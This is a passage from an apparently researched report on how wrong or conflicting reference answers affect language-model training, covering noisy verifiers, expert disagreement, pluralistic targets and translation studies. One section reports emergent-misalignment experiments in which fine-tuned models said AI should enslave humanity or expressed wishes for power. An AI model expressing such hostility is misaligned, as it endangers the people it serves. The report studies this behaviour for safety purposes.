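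In experiments, random errors have had fairly mild effects. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write code. At the error rates they tried up to 20%, average scores stayed within 1 percentage point of those from training without errors, and at 30% they stayed within about 2 points. They caution that the losses could be larger given the uncertainty, and that their results don't establish a safe level for other settings. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors can lower a model's final accuracy if the developer stops training after a fixed time or penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

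Unlike a random grading error, an expert's wrong answer skews the grading in the same way every time the prompt comes up. The right answer always fails, and an answer with the expert's mistake always passes. For those two answers, a and b are both 1, so J is −1. The model can improve on that prompt only through training on other prompts.

Two studies from 2026 tested wrong references of this kind and reached opposite conclusions. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no safe level of error. Models did measurably worse even when 20% to 30% of the references were wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that most of their models did about as well with up to 30% wrong references as with correct ones. Their Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science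 with as many as 70% wrong.

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong references | The model's own wrong answers, re-checked to remove correct ones | The model's most frequent wrong answer to each problem |
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion parameters, for mathematics | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Subjects | Mathematics, database queries | Mathematics, science, puzzles about graphs |
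| Choice of problems | A large public set | Only problems the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |
| Score | One answer per problem, always the most likely next token | Average of 16 answers sampled at random |

Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the conflict in this field to the kind of error studied, since some researchers flip the grader's verdicts at random while others use the model's own mistakes. That would explain why Plesner and colleagues' results differ from Zhu and Kang's. It can't explain the conflict here, because both studies in it used the model's own mistakes.

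Some of the disagreement is about what counts as tolerating errors. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, training with 10% of the references wrong lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points compared with training on correct references, and training with all of them wrong lowered scores by 9.8 points. The drop at 20% to 30% is therefore probably a few points, which one researcher might call measurable and another close to clean. Similarly, a Qwen model that keeps improving with 70% wrong references could still be several points worse than one trained on correct references.

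Some of Rahman and colleagues' wrong references may also have been right. Zhu and Kang checked 20 answers from an existing set of supposedly wrong ones and found that eight were correct. Often the original reference listed only one of several valid answers, or the checking program didn't recognise the same answer in another form. After checking the full set with language models, they removed 16.4% of it. If Rahman and colleagues' data had the same problem, its true error rates were lower than the stated ones. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that their models already answered correctly some of the time.

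The effect of wrong references depends on the model. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Llama's results got worse once half the references were wrong. So did Qwen's on graph puzzles, which probably appeared little in its pretraining. In mathematics, Llama earned rewards almost as quickly from wrong references as from correct ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Llama's written reasoning often failed to support its final answer, even when that answer was correct.

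Supervised fine-tuning on good references made a model less vulnerable to bad ones later. Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama base model extra pretraining on mathematics, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. The model then improved through reinforcement learning even when 70% of the references were wrong. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning, after the same pretraining, brought only modest gains. So experts who write out correct reasoning may partly protect a model from mistakes in the answers later used to grade it.

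Changing the training algorithm helped less. Zhu and Kang made half the references wrong and tried five variants of the algorithm, one of which corrects for a known error rate. All five still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct references.

### Why wrong answers sometimes seem to help

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported results that appeared to show that correct references were almost unnecessary. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding matches with correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, and rewarding matches with wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only the right format raised it by 13.8 points.

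After re-checking the set from *Spurious Rewards*, Zhu and Kang used it to repeat the experiment with wrong answers. The model now scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct references, and no better than with a reward for putting the final answer in a box. The wrong answers seem to have taught it little beyond the format. Given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

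This doesn't explain the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. They argue that clipping makes the model's existing habits more frequent, even when the reward carries no information. For Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is reasoning in the style of code, which happens to help with mathematics.

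The test problems may also have been in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi report that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also question the size of such gains. They say that a trained model should at least beat the original model's score with a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no further training.

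Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled. But Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a newer mathematics test. The result is therefore weak evidence that a developer can do without accurate references. It shows more clearly that a rising score on an old test doesn't prove the references were accurate.

### Mistakes that people actually made

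In all these experiments, researchers or models supplied the wrong answers. Zhu and Kang also ran a test with mistakes people had made while trying to answer correctly. They used BIRD, a public set of questions about databases, each with a human-written query in SQL, the standard language for getting information out of a database. Such a query can look right but be wrong, for example because the question is ambiguous or a column doesn't contain what its name suggests.

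One researcher proposed corrections to 600 of BIRD's training examples and another checked them. They found that 372 examples, or 62%, needed correcting. The researchers then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original examples. Mistakes in the test couldn't explain the difference, because the test questions came from a separate set whose reference answers other people had already corrected. The algorithm that corrects for a known error rate didn't reliably help here either.

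Of the experiments on wrong references in reinforcement learning, this one is the closest to what a developer faces, and it used much larger models than the others. The size of the loss may be different in a data set where, say, 5% of the references are wrong. The experiment also does not measure the effect of supervised fine-tuning on the faulty queries, because it used them only to grade queries the model wrote.

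### When bad advice changes a model's character

Wrong references have made models worse at the task they were trained on and sometimes at related tasks. In 2025, researchers found that training on bad answers about a narrow topic could also make a model hostile or dangerous on unrelated topics, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

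Bad professional advice has the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, so a model trained only on bad medical answers could express a wish for power over people. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

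In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on different mixtures of correct and incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Misaligned behaviour appeared once 25% to 75% of the answers were bad, depending on the field. Inside the model, they found a pattern of activity associated with morally dubious characters in its pretraining text. This pattern became stronger with as little as 5% bad answers, which was too few to change the model's behaviour on their tests. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good answers largely restored its behaviour.

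In these three studies the bad answers were deliberately bad, and language models wrote most of them on instruction. An honest physician's mistakes are different, and the difference probably matters. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on code with the same security holes, but with the user asking for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned. The faulty code alone was not enough to cause misalignment, so the model seems to have responded to what the answers implied about the person giving them. Secretly sabotaging a user's program implies malice in a way that a dentist's outdated antibiotic recommendation does not.

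But a model is trained only on the text, and a single careless "Take ibuprofen" is identical to a malicious one. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so an answer doesn't have to sound malicious to have this effect. An honest set of references differs in its overall pattern, because most of its answers are right and its mistakes don't consistently put the user in danger.

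An ordinary error rate of a few percent is well below the level at which Wang and colleagues saw behaviour change. But keeping only the prompts that a strong model gets "wrong" can raise the error rate from 5% to more than half, as calculated earlier, which is within the range in which deliberately bad advice caused misalignment. None of these three experiments used sincere mistakes, so we don't know whether they would have the same effect at that concentration. A direct test would fine-tune one model on experts' real mistakes and another on an equal number of deliberately harmful answers to the same prompts, then ask both about unrelated subjects. For now, the well-supported reason to remove honest mistakes is that they make a model less accurate, but they might also make it malicious, which is a reason to test its behaviour outside the field it trained on.

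## What does a model learn when experts disagree, and what should the target be then?

Two experts can write conflicting reference answers without either making a mistake. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I've torn my Achilles tendon. Do I need an operation?" One surgeon writes that the patient should have the tendon stitched within two weeks. Another writes that it will heal in a supportive boot, with physiotherapy. Both sound certain, and the developer has to decide which answer, if either, the model should copy.

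### Why experts disagree

The two answers could differ for at least four reasons:

- One surgeon may have made a mistake, such as relying on a trial that its journal later retracted.
- The question may leave out something important. Both surgeons would treat a 25-year-old footballer in one way and an 80-year-old with diabetes in another, but each imagined a different patient.
- The evidence may be inconclusive. Two schools of surgeons have read the same trials and drawn different conclusions.
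- The surgeons may have different values. They agree on the chances of a second tear and of an infected wound, but one cares more about getting the patient back to sport and the other more about avoiding complications.

A developer can often find out why experts disagree by going back to them. A surgeon who relied on a retracted study will usually withdraw the answer after seeing the retraction notice. If both surgeons agree once they know the patient's age and health, the question left out information they needed. If they still disagree, the developer can ask each of them to predict how both treatments would turn out. They probably disagree about the evidence if their predictions differ, and about values if they predict the same outcomes but recommend different treatments.

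### How much experts disagree about chatbots' answers

OpenAI's HealthBench includes judgments in which two or more physicians separately decided whether the same chatbot answer met the same criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the answer-criterion pairs.

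Little of this came from unusually strict or lenient individuals. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. That share includes both disagreement between physicians and differences in whether answers meet a criterion. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree about it. That chance was 22%, so the variance from disagreement was 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, so disagreement made up about 60% of the total. Part of that may be inconsistency, since a physician might grade the same answer differently on another day. No physician graded the same case twice, so the size of that part is unknown.

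Missing information led to much more disagreement among graders than medical ambiguity did. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled 711 of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where a prompt was unclear or lacked information, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty (an odds ratio of 2.55). Where the only uncertainty was medical ambiguity, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, so ambiguity had no measurable effect. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

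The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, so their agreement doesn't show that they would give the same advice when medicine is uncertain. Surgeons who favor different treatments can easily agree that an answer should mention the uncertainty and that it did. Consistent with this, disagreement was lowest (19.2%) for the group of criteria about hedging and highest (30.0%) for the group about asking the user for more context.

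Three psychiatrists agreed much less in a study of chatbot replies about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had them score 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. For each quality, the researchers calculated a coefficient that estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or chance. The coefficients ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor.

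Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists wanted different things from a chatbot. One of them gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for how clearly they stated the chatbot's limits, because hardly any reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The psychiatrists' ratings differed most on replies about hallucinations and suicide, and least on replies about attention deficit disorder.

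The low coefficients can make the ratings look further apart than they were. A typical rating was about half a point from the panel's average. Such coefficients also fall when replies are similar in quality, because there are smaller differences for the raters to agree on. The study shows that trained experts can hold incompatible standards, but it included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how often they do.

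Both studies measured how experts rate answers, not how they write them. Written answers might differ more because writers also choose what to mention, though the extra differences might be harmless variations in wording.

Experts agree more on some questions than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user, but 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers test AI agents, reports agreement of 0.83 among annotators who looked for ambiguity and similar faults in the tasks of a test for web-browsing agents.

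Experts can also agree with one another and still differ from the public. *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compared safety labels from a company's specialists with ratings of the same 350 conversations by 123 crowd workers. One specialist wrote each gold label and five others verified it. The crowd's majority differed from the gold label on 34% of the conversations, usually because the crowd considered a conversation safe and the specialists didn't. Such specialists also write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may differ from the crowd partly because they know the company's rules. Anyone who builds a dataset with gold labels on questions of values therefore needs to state whose values the labels represent.

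### Two schools in one training set

Suppose 60% of the surgeons who write references recommend an operation and 40% recommend a boot. All of them write with full confidence, and nothing in the prompts shows which group will answer. By the mixture result, supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards recommending an operation in 60% of its answers and a boot in 40%. No surgeon wrote "Surgeons disagree about this", so training moves the probability of that answer towards zero, and patients don't find out about the dispute.

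The exact split is a prediction rather than a measurement. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) expect the same of models trained on internet text, though they add that overfitting and hints in the text can change the proportions. Krestnikov's small models came close to such a split when trained on equal numbers of correct solutions and solutions that followed one false rule. A base model that already strongly favours surgery might end up above 60%, since Xue and colleagues found that a model's high-confidence beliefs tend to resist fine-tuning.

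The developer can also change the split without more training by changing how the model picks its words. If the model always gives its most likely answer, every patient gets school A's answer. Many systems sharpen the probabilities less than that. One common setting (a "temperature" of 0.5) squares them and rescales them to add up to 1, which would turn 60% into 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%.

Always choosing the most likely next token can make the model give the minority's answer. Suppose 60% of the surgeons belong to school A and would operate, while 40% belong to school B and would recommend a boot. Half of school A's surgeons begin their answers with "Surgery" and half with "You", while every school B surgeon begins with "Wear". The first tokens then have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the model always starts with "Wear" and recommends a boot.

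Now suppose the patient also asks, in the same message, when to start walking and which complication to watch for. Each school has its own answers. If the model chose a school separately for each question, all three answers would come from school A with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and all three from school B with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. The other 72% of replies would mix the schools. A patient might read that a boot is enough, and then that the surgical wound could become infected.

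As in the example of Dr A and Dr B, a trained model avoids this because its earlier words affect which expert it imitates in the rest of the answer. If t is the text so far, the probability that a school A surgeon is writing is

P(A|t) = 0.6 p_A(t) / [0.6 p_A(t) + 0.4 p_B(t)],

where p_A(t) and p_B(t) are the probabilities that a surgeon from each school would write t. An opening such as "A torn Achilles needs prompt treatment" is equally likely from either school and leaves the figure at 60%. If 90% of school A's surgeons and 10% of school B's would begin by mentioning a surgical clinic, that opening raises it to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or 93%. Once the text recommends an operation, which no school B surgeon does, the figure is 100% and the rest of the reply follows school A. The model doesn't have to work out this formula explicitly, but the training loss is lowest when its predictions agree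 with it.

The protection applies only within a single conversation. If a patient asks the three questions in separate chats without mentioning the earlier replies, the model makes each choice independently, and the patient has a 72% chance of getting mixed advice.

### What a reward does to the split

Reinforcement learning treats the same disagreement differently. Suppose that for each answer the grader picks one surgeon at random and gives a reward of 1 if the model's recommendation matches that surgeon's, and 0 otherwise. If the model recommends an operation with probability q, its average reward is

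0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

This is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model towards recommending an operation to everyone. "Surgeons disagree about this" matches neither school and gets no reward. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model may not preserve much of the split. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, training multiplies the odds of school A by e², or about 7.4, and raises its share from 60% to 92%. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes the same narrowing in models trained to reason, and cites earlier work showing that a bonus for varied output isn't always enough to prevent it.

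A different reward can teach the model the size of the split. The model outputs an estimate s of the share of surgeons who would operate. Training then samples one surgeon at random and subtracts (1 − s)² from the reward if that surgeon would operate, or s² if not. If 60% of surgeons would operate, the average penalty is 0.6(1 − s)² + 0.4s², which is smallest at s = 0.6, so the model gets the highest average reward by reporting the true share.

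*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of this kind to train an eight-billion-parameter model to name three possible diagnoses for a patient, each with a stated confidence. The paper compared it with a model trained to give one diagnosis and a confidence, run three times per patient. The three-diagnosis model scored 0.77 for correct diagnoses found, against 0.65 for the single-diagnosis model, and used less than half as much text. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-diagnosis model. Asking the single-diagnosis model for a list, without retraining it, did worse on both measures. The data set gave a list of plausible diagnoses for each patient, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to state several possibilities, but it doesn't test whether a model can do this when schools reject each other's treatment.

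### How a user's wording can pick the school

So far, nothing in the prompt has hinted at who will answer. Real prompts contain many hints. Suppose that of 100 references, 40 answer questions in British spelling and 60 answer questions in American spelling, and that school B is more common in Britain:

| Spelling of the prompt | Written by school A | Written by school B | Chance that a user hears school A |
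|---|---|---|---|
| British | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| American | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| All prompts | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The model can learn to recommend a boot to three quarters of the people who write "physiotherapy programme" and an operation to most of those who write "physical therapy program". The users don't know that their wording affected the recommendation. A developer who checks only the overall split will see the expected 60% and miss the problem.

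*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an extreme example with two equally large groups. In one group 80% of people choose an option, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the groups matches the overall figure of 50% exactly but is wrong about both. The survey also recommends rewording a prompt in ways that shouldn't matter and checking whether the output changes.

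Some cues, such as the patient's age, should change the answer. The training loss doesn't distinguish a good medical reason from a spelling habit, so the developer has to. The developer can have surgeons from both schools answer the same prompts, which removes the link between the prompt's wording and the school.

### Four possible targets

Two of the four kinds of disagreement have fairly clear remedies. If a surgeon made a mistake, the developer should correct or remove the answer. If the question lacked information, a better reference answer includes a question about the patient's age and health, or separate advice for each likely case.

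Rival schools and differing values leave a real choice. Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models represent a range of legitimate views instead of a single average, have proposed several goals that translate into different targets:

| Target | What the patient with the torn tendon hears |
|---|---|
| One agreed answer | The same recommendation as everyone else |
| Several references for one prompt | One school's recommendation, depending on chance or wording |
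| References labelled by school | The recommendation of whichever school the user or developer selects |
| One answer that reports the division | Both recommendations, with the reasons for each |

Sorensen and colleagues call a model "distributionally pluralistic" if its answers vary in the same proportions as a population's, "steerably pluralistic" if it faithfully adopts a view on request, and "Overton pluralistic" if it presents all the reasonable answers. (In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.) These three terms correspond to the last three rows of the table.

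### One agreed answer

Sometimes a model has to make a single recommendation. A program that books operations must either book one or not, and a patient who is bleeding needs one instruction. A single answer also means that patients with the same injury are treated alike, and a hospital can check it in advance and take responsibility for it. If the experts reach the answer through discussion, they may also find mistakes and missing details that would remain if their answers were only collected.

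The developer can let experts vote or ask them to discuss the question until they settle on an answer, a process called adjudication. Experts should vote on whole answers, because voting on each part separately can produce an answer that none of them recommended. Suppose three surgeons consider an operation, early walking and a blood thinner, and each rejects a different step and accepts the other two. Every step then has a two-to-one majority, so the resulting plan includes all three.

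Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can resolve disputes like the one between their psychiatrists. The raters had already attended a joint training session, and the researchers argue that a longer one might produce conformity instead of better judgment. The psychiatrists also disagreed about the standard itself, and as one of them said, "There's no blood test for a good response." To agree, one of them would have had to abandon a defensible approach to care.

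Jafari and colleagues object most strongly to averaging experts' ratings. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 and another gives it 2, the average of 3 may represent nobody's standard. A vote between written answers avoids this problem because somebody wrote the winning answer. It still trains the model on one school's policy, but the developer can at least say which one. For a service with a known purpose, such as a crisis hotline, Jafari and colleagues accept that developers might give more weight to experts whose approach suits that purpose. They think this doesn't work for a general chatbot, whose next user might be idly curious or in danger.

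### Several references for one prompt

A developer who buys only one answer per prompt may never find out that 40% of surgeons would have written the opposite. Buying answers from several experts preserves the disagreement, so it is a sensible way to collect data even if the final target is something else.

Training on all the answers suits tasks where variety is the aim. Ten writers' openings to the same story show a model ten ways to begin it, and a reader who sees only one loses nothing. It also suits models that researchers use to imitate a population, for example to test a survey before paying people to answer it.

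Ordinary post-training seems to make models worse at such imitation. Sorensen and colleagues gave opinion and personality questions to several base models and their fine-tuned versions, then measured how far each model's spread of answers was from people's. The fine-tuned version was further away in 23 of 24 comparisons. On American opinions, one Llama 2 model's distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means identical. The fine-tuned versions had gone through different kinds of training, so we can't tell from these results what training on several references per prompt would have done.

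A small overall distance can also hide the loss of a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani describe a question on which people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers. A model that splits 70%, 30% and 0% has misplaced only a tenth of the probability, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

Using several targets is a poor choice for the torn tendon, because patients would get one school's advice by chance without knowing that chance had decided. A hospital would have trouble defending a secret lottery between surgery and a boot, even if the odds exactly matched its surgeons' opinions.

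### References labelled by school

The developer can add a line to each training prompt that names the expert's school, such as "Answer as a surgeon who favours operating." This line, like the customer's file in the payment example, gives the model the hidden fact that determined the answer, so the model learns to follow the school named in the prompt.

Each answer stays coherent, neither school's approach is lost in a compromise, and a hospital can choose the approach its own surgeons use. Jafari and colleagues similarly propose that experts who rate answers declare their clinical approach before they begin, and that the developer keep their scores separate.

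Training a model on an individual expert's scores can help it match that expert, but it helps more for some experts than others. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used scores that nine experts had given business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. Before fine-tuning, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model matched an expert's exact score between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. After fine-tuning on a small number of that expert's scores, it matched between 22% and 46% of the time. The match rate rose for all nine experts, but by less than half a percentage point for one and by 37 points for another.

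Descriptions of how the experts judged were less useful. Lin and colleagues also tried a technique that edits the model's parameters directly, using information about each expert's background. When they added the experts' stated criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for only one. The experts may have relied on judgment they couldn't put into words. They also wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may have been rationalisations. A label such as "favours operating" should therefore be based on many examples of what those surgeons recommend, not just on their stated principles. The experts in this study also gave scores, and a written answer gives a model much more to imitate.

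A model given a school's label can also exaggerate that school's views. If told to favour the boot, it might recommend it even for an injury on which both schools would operate. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a change in output doesn't prove that the model has moved closer to the group's real views, and they recommend including questions on which the groups agree. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models with organisations' decision policies and found that models with similar accuracy in one field could follow those policies to very different degrees. A model whose recommendations are usually accurate may still fail on an unusual patient if it has learned what a school usually recommends but not why.

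The largest practical difficulty is that a patient who has never heard of the two schools can't choose between them. The developer therefore still has to pick one of the other targets as the default for prompts without a label.

### One answer that reports the division

For the torn tendon, such a reference might read: "Some surgeons prefer to operate, mainly to lower the risk of a second tear. Others prefer a boot, which avoids the risks of surgery. A surgeon can explain how your age, health and sport affect the choice, and it's best to see one soon because either treatment should start early."

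This is the only one of the four targets from which the patient learns that there is a choice to make. If most references on the subject take this form, the advice also depends much less on chance and spelling. The case for this target is strongest when the dispute is about values. A surgeon knows more than the patient about the risk of infection, but not about how much playing football again is worth to the patient, so the share of surgeons on each side matters little.

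Surgeons who are sure of their own school may not write such an answer unless asked, and may then describe the other school unfairly. The developer could have one surgeon from each school approve the text. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people for answers, grouping the similar ones, discarding those with too little support, and training the model on a synthesis of the rest.

Wu and Bodhwani divide the quality of an answer that presents several views into coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of the supported views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the included views that have support. If surgeons support three treatments and the model lists four, including two of those three, coverage is 2/3 and validity is 1/2. Developers need both measures because a model can raise its coverage by listing more views.

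Several groups have tested this goal since 2024. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give several perspectives in a single answer, whereas an earlier system combined a base model with several specialised ones. Chatbots may already do some of this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that longer conversational answers typically include a few views. But the evidence is thin, since only four of the 29 studies that met Wu and Bodhwani's stricter criteria tested whether a model covered the range of views. All four used a general population as the standard rather than a particular country or group.

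*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) argues that including one group's perspective can make another group approve of the answer less, and that longer answers are harder to read. The paper contrasts this with an earlier measure, based on a study of 1,208 people, in which every added perspective improves the score. Surgeons might likewise approve less of an answer that includes a paragraph about the other school, and patients might stop reading before they reach the advice to see someone soon.

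The reference also shouldn't say that 60% of surgeons would operate just because 60% of the developer's contractors would. Those contractors may come mostly from one country, or from hospitals where people happened to see the job advertisement. A survey of the profession would justify giving a percentage. Sorensen and colleagues recommend stating how much support or certainty each view has, but noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this.

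### When one side is wrong

If the 40% who recommend a boot had missed a change in the guidelines, like a dentist who still prescribes clindamycin, "Surgeons disagree" would be true but misleading, because patients would think both treatments were acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a developer who defines the range of reasonable answers badly risks creating this kind of false balance.

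"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population agree with it. An outdated rule that 40% of a profession follows could pass the second test, although the paper also allows developers to add restrictions, such as safety. On a factual question, the developer should therefore ask each school for its evidence and have someone from neither school check whether that evidence is current.

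References can teach a model to make this distinction. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on references that assess each of several documents, name the type of conflict between them, and then answer the question. Of the 943 examples for training and validation, 158 involved conflicting opinions, 136 outdated information, and only 20 misinformation, so a model gets little practice with the cases where false balance does the most harm.

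The majority can also be wrong. If the 60% are following the outdated rule, a vote selects the mistake, and a reward for matching a random surgeon trains the model to repeat it to every patient. An answer that reports the disagreement would at least mention the correct treatment, but as the less popular option. Giving more weight to experts with good records can help if someone has checked enough of the experts' earlier answers to identify them.

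## Does copying experts hold a model to their level, and does that make it safer?

If a model learns medicine by copying physicians' answers, it seems that it can at best become as good as the physicians. The mixture result gives this ceiling an exact form. Let R_i be the average score that expert i's answers earn, and suppose that all the experts answer the same kinds of prompts. A model that reproduces their mixture perfectly then earns

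R = Σ_i w_i R_i.

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the model can't beat the best expert and will usually do worse. If three physicians contribute equally and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, a model that imitates them perfectly is right 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for experts who contribute equally to every kind of prompt.

Real contributors specialise, which loosens the limit. Suppose a heart specialist and a kidney specialist are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% of the time in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 75%. If each writes references only in their own field, a model that imitates them perfectly scores 90% without correcting any of their mistakes. The limit still applies within each field, so a model needs something besides perfect imitation to beat the best heart specialist on heart questions.

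### Translations that outscore the reference

Translation allows a direct test because an automatic scorer can rate human and machine translations of the same sentence. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, argued that supervised fine-tuning "inherently caps model performance at the quality level of the training data", and then asked how good that data was. They took 2,009 sentences per language pair from FLORES-200, a respected collection of human translations that includes English, German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. They used two scorers that need no reference translation to compare the human versions with those of GPT-4 and ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. The ranges below come from the two scorers.

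| Share of sentences where the model beat the human version | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 60–73% | 35–42% |
| GPT-4 | 54–79% | 38–49% |

The figures for translation into English are weaker evidence against human translators than they look, because the English "reference" is actually the original text. The makers of FLORES-200 took sentences from English-language Wikimedia sites and had people translate them into other languages. Xu and colleagues give the English sentence "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" as an example of a flawed reference. Working from the Chinese version, both models wrote that it was the fifth time Martelly had been selected, and they spelled out that the CEP is Haiti's electoral council. But Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and the original almost certainly means that the country was on its fifth electoral council under him. The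 Chinese translator seems to have misread the sentence and the models repeated the mistake, so the reference is probably the only correct version of the three. The right-hand column is a fairer test of human translators, who still won more often than they lost there.

Xu and colleagues next trained ALMA further, using the scorers to rank the human version of each sentence, GPT-4's and ALMA's own. Fine-tuning on the best of the three raised ALMA's average on XCOMET, one of the scorers, from 86.7 to 88.4 for translations into English, but lowered it from 92.8 to 92.5 for translations out of English. Preference training, which taught the model to favour the best version over the worst, brought the averages to 89.1 and 94.1. So most of the gain came from showing the model what to avoid as well as what to copy. Four bilingual readers compared 400 of ALMA's translations from Chinese before and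 after the preference training, and their average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6, which suggests that the improvement wasn't just an artefact of the scorers.

This experiment doesn't compare the best of three with the human reference as a target. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, made that comparison by fine-tuning ALMA on several sets of targets for the same sentences:

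| Targets | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA before further training) | 87.80 | 91.91 |
| Human references | 88.04 | 92.35 |
| ALMA's own translations | 88.17 | 91.94 |
| GPT-4's translations | 89.81 | 91.96 |
| Best of the three | 89.13 | 92.38 |

GPT-4's translations made the best targets for translation into English, where the scorers rated them above the human references. For translation from English, the scorers slightly favored the references, and training on those worked better than training on GPT-4's output. Choosing the best of three translations added almost nothing in that direction. The quality of the targets therefore limits what a model gains from them, and human translations aren't always the best. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues assumed they were, making the human version the winner of every pair in preference training, ALMA's scores fell to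 81.95 and 86.97.

In a newer experiment with a nine-billion-parameter model, *M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found even less difference between human and machine targets. It measured XCOMET and coverage, another model's estimate of how much of the original meaning survives. Fine-tuning on human references gave 97.06 for coverage and 87.72 on XCOMET, while fine-tuning on top-ranked machine translations gave 96.81 and 87.79. Preference training on several pairs per sentence reached 97.87 and 89.67, which put the model ahead of GPT-4o-mini, the source of half the translations it learned from.

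Wang and colleagues also found that automatic scorers tend to penalize fluent translations too little for leaving something out. One example was a German instruction to recycle only completely emptied containers. A translation that dropped both "only" and "completely" scored 69, higher than the 45 given to one that dropped just "completely". One of the scorers with this weakness produced half of the 2024 comparisons between models and human translators, so those percentages are rough.

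### A chess model that outplays its teachers

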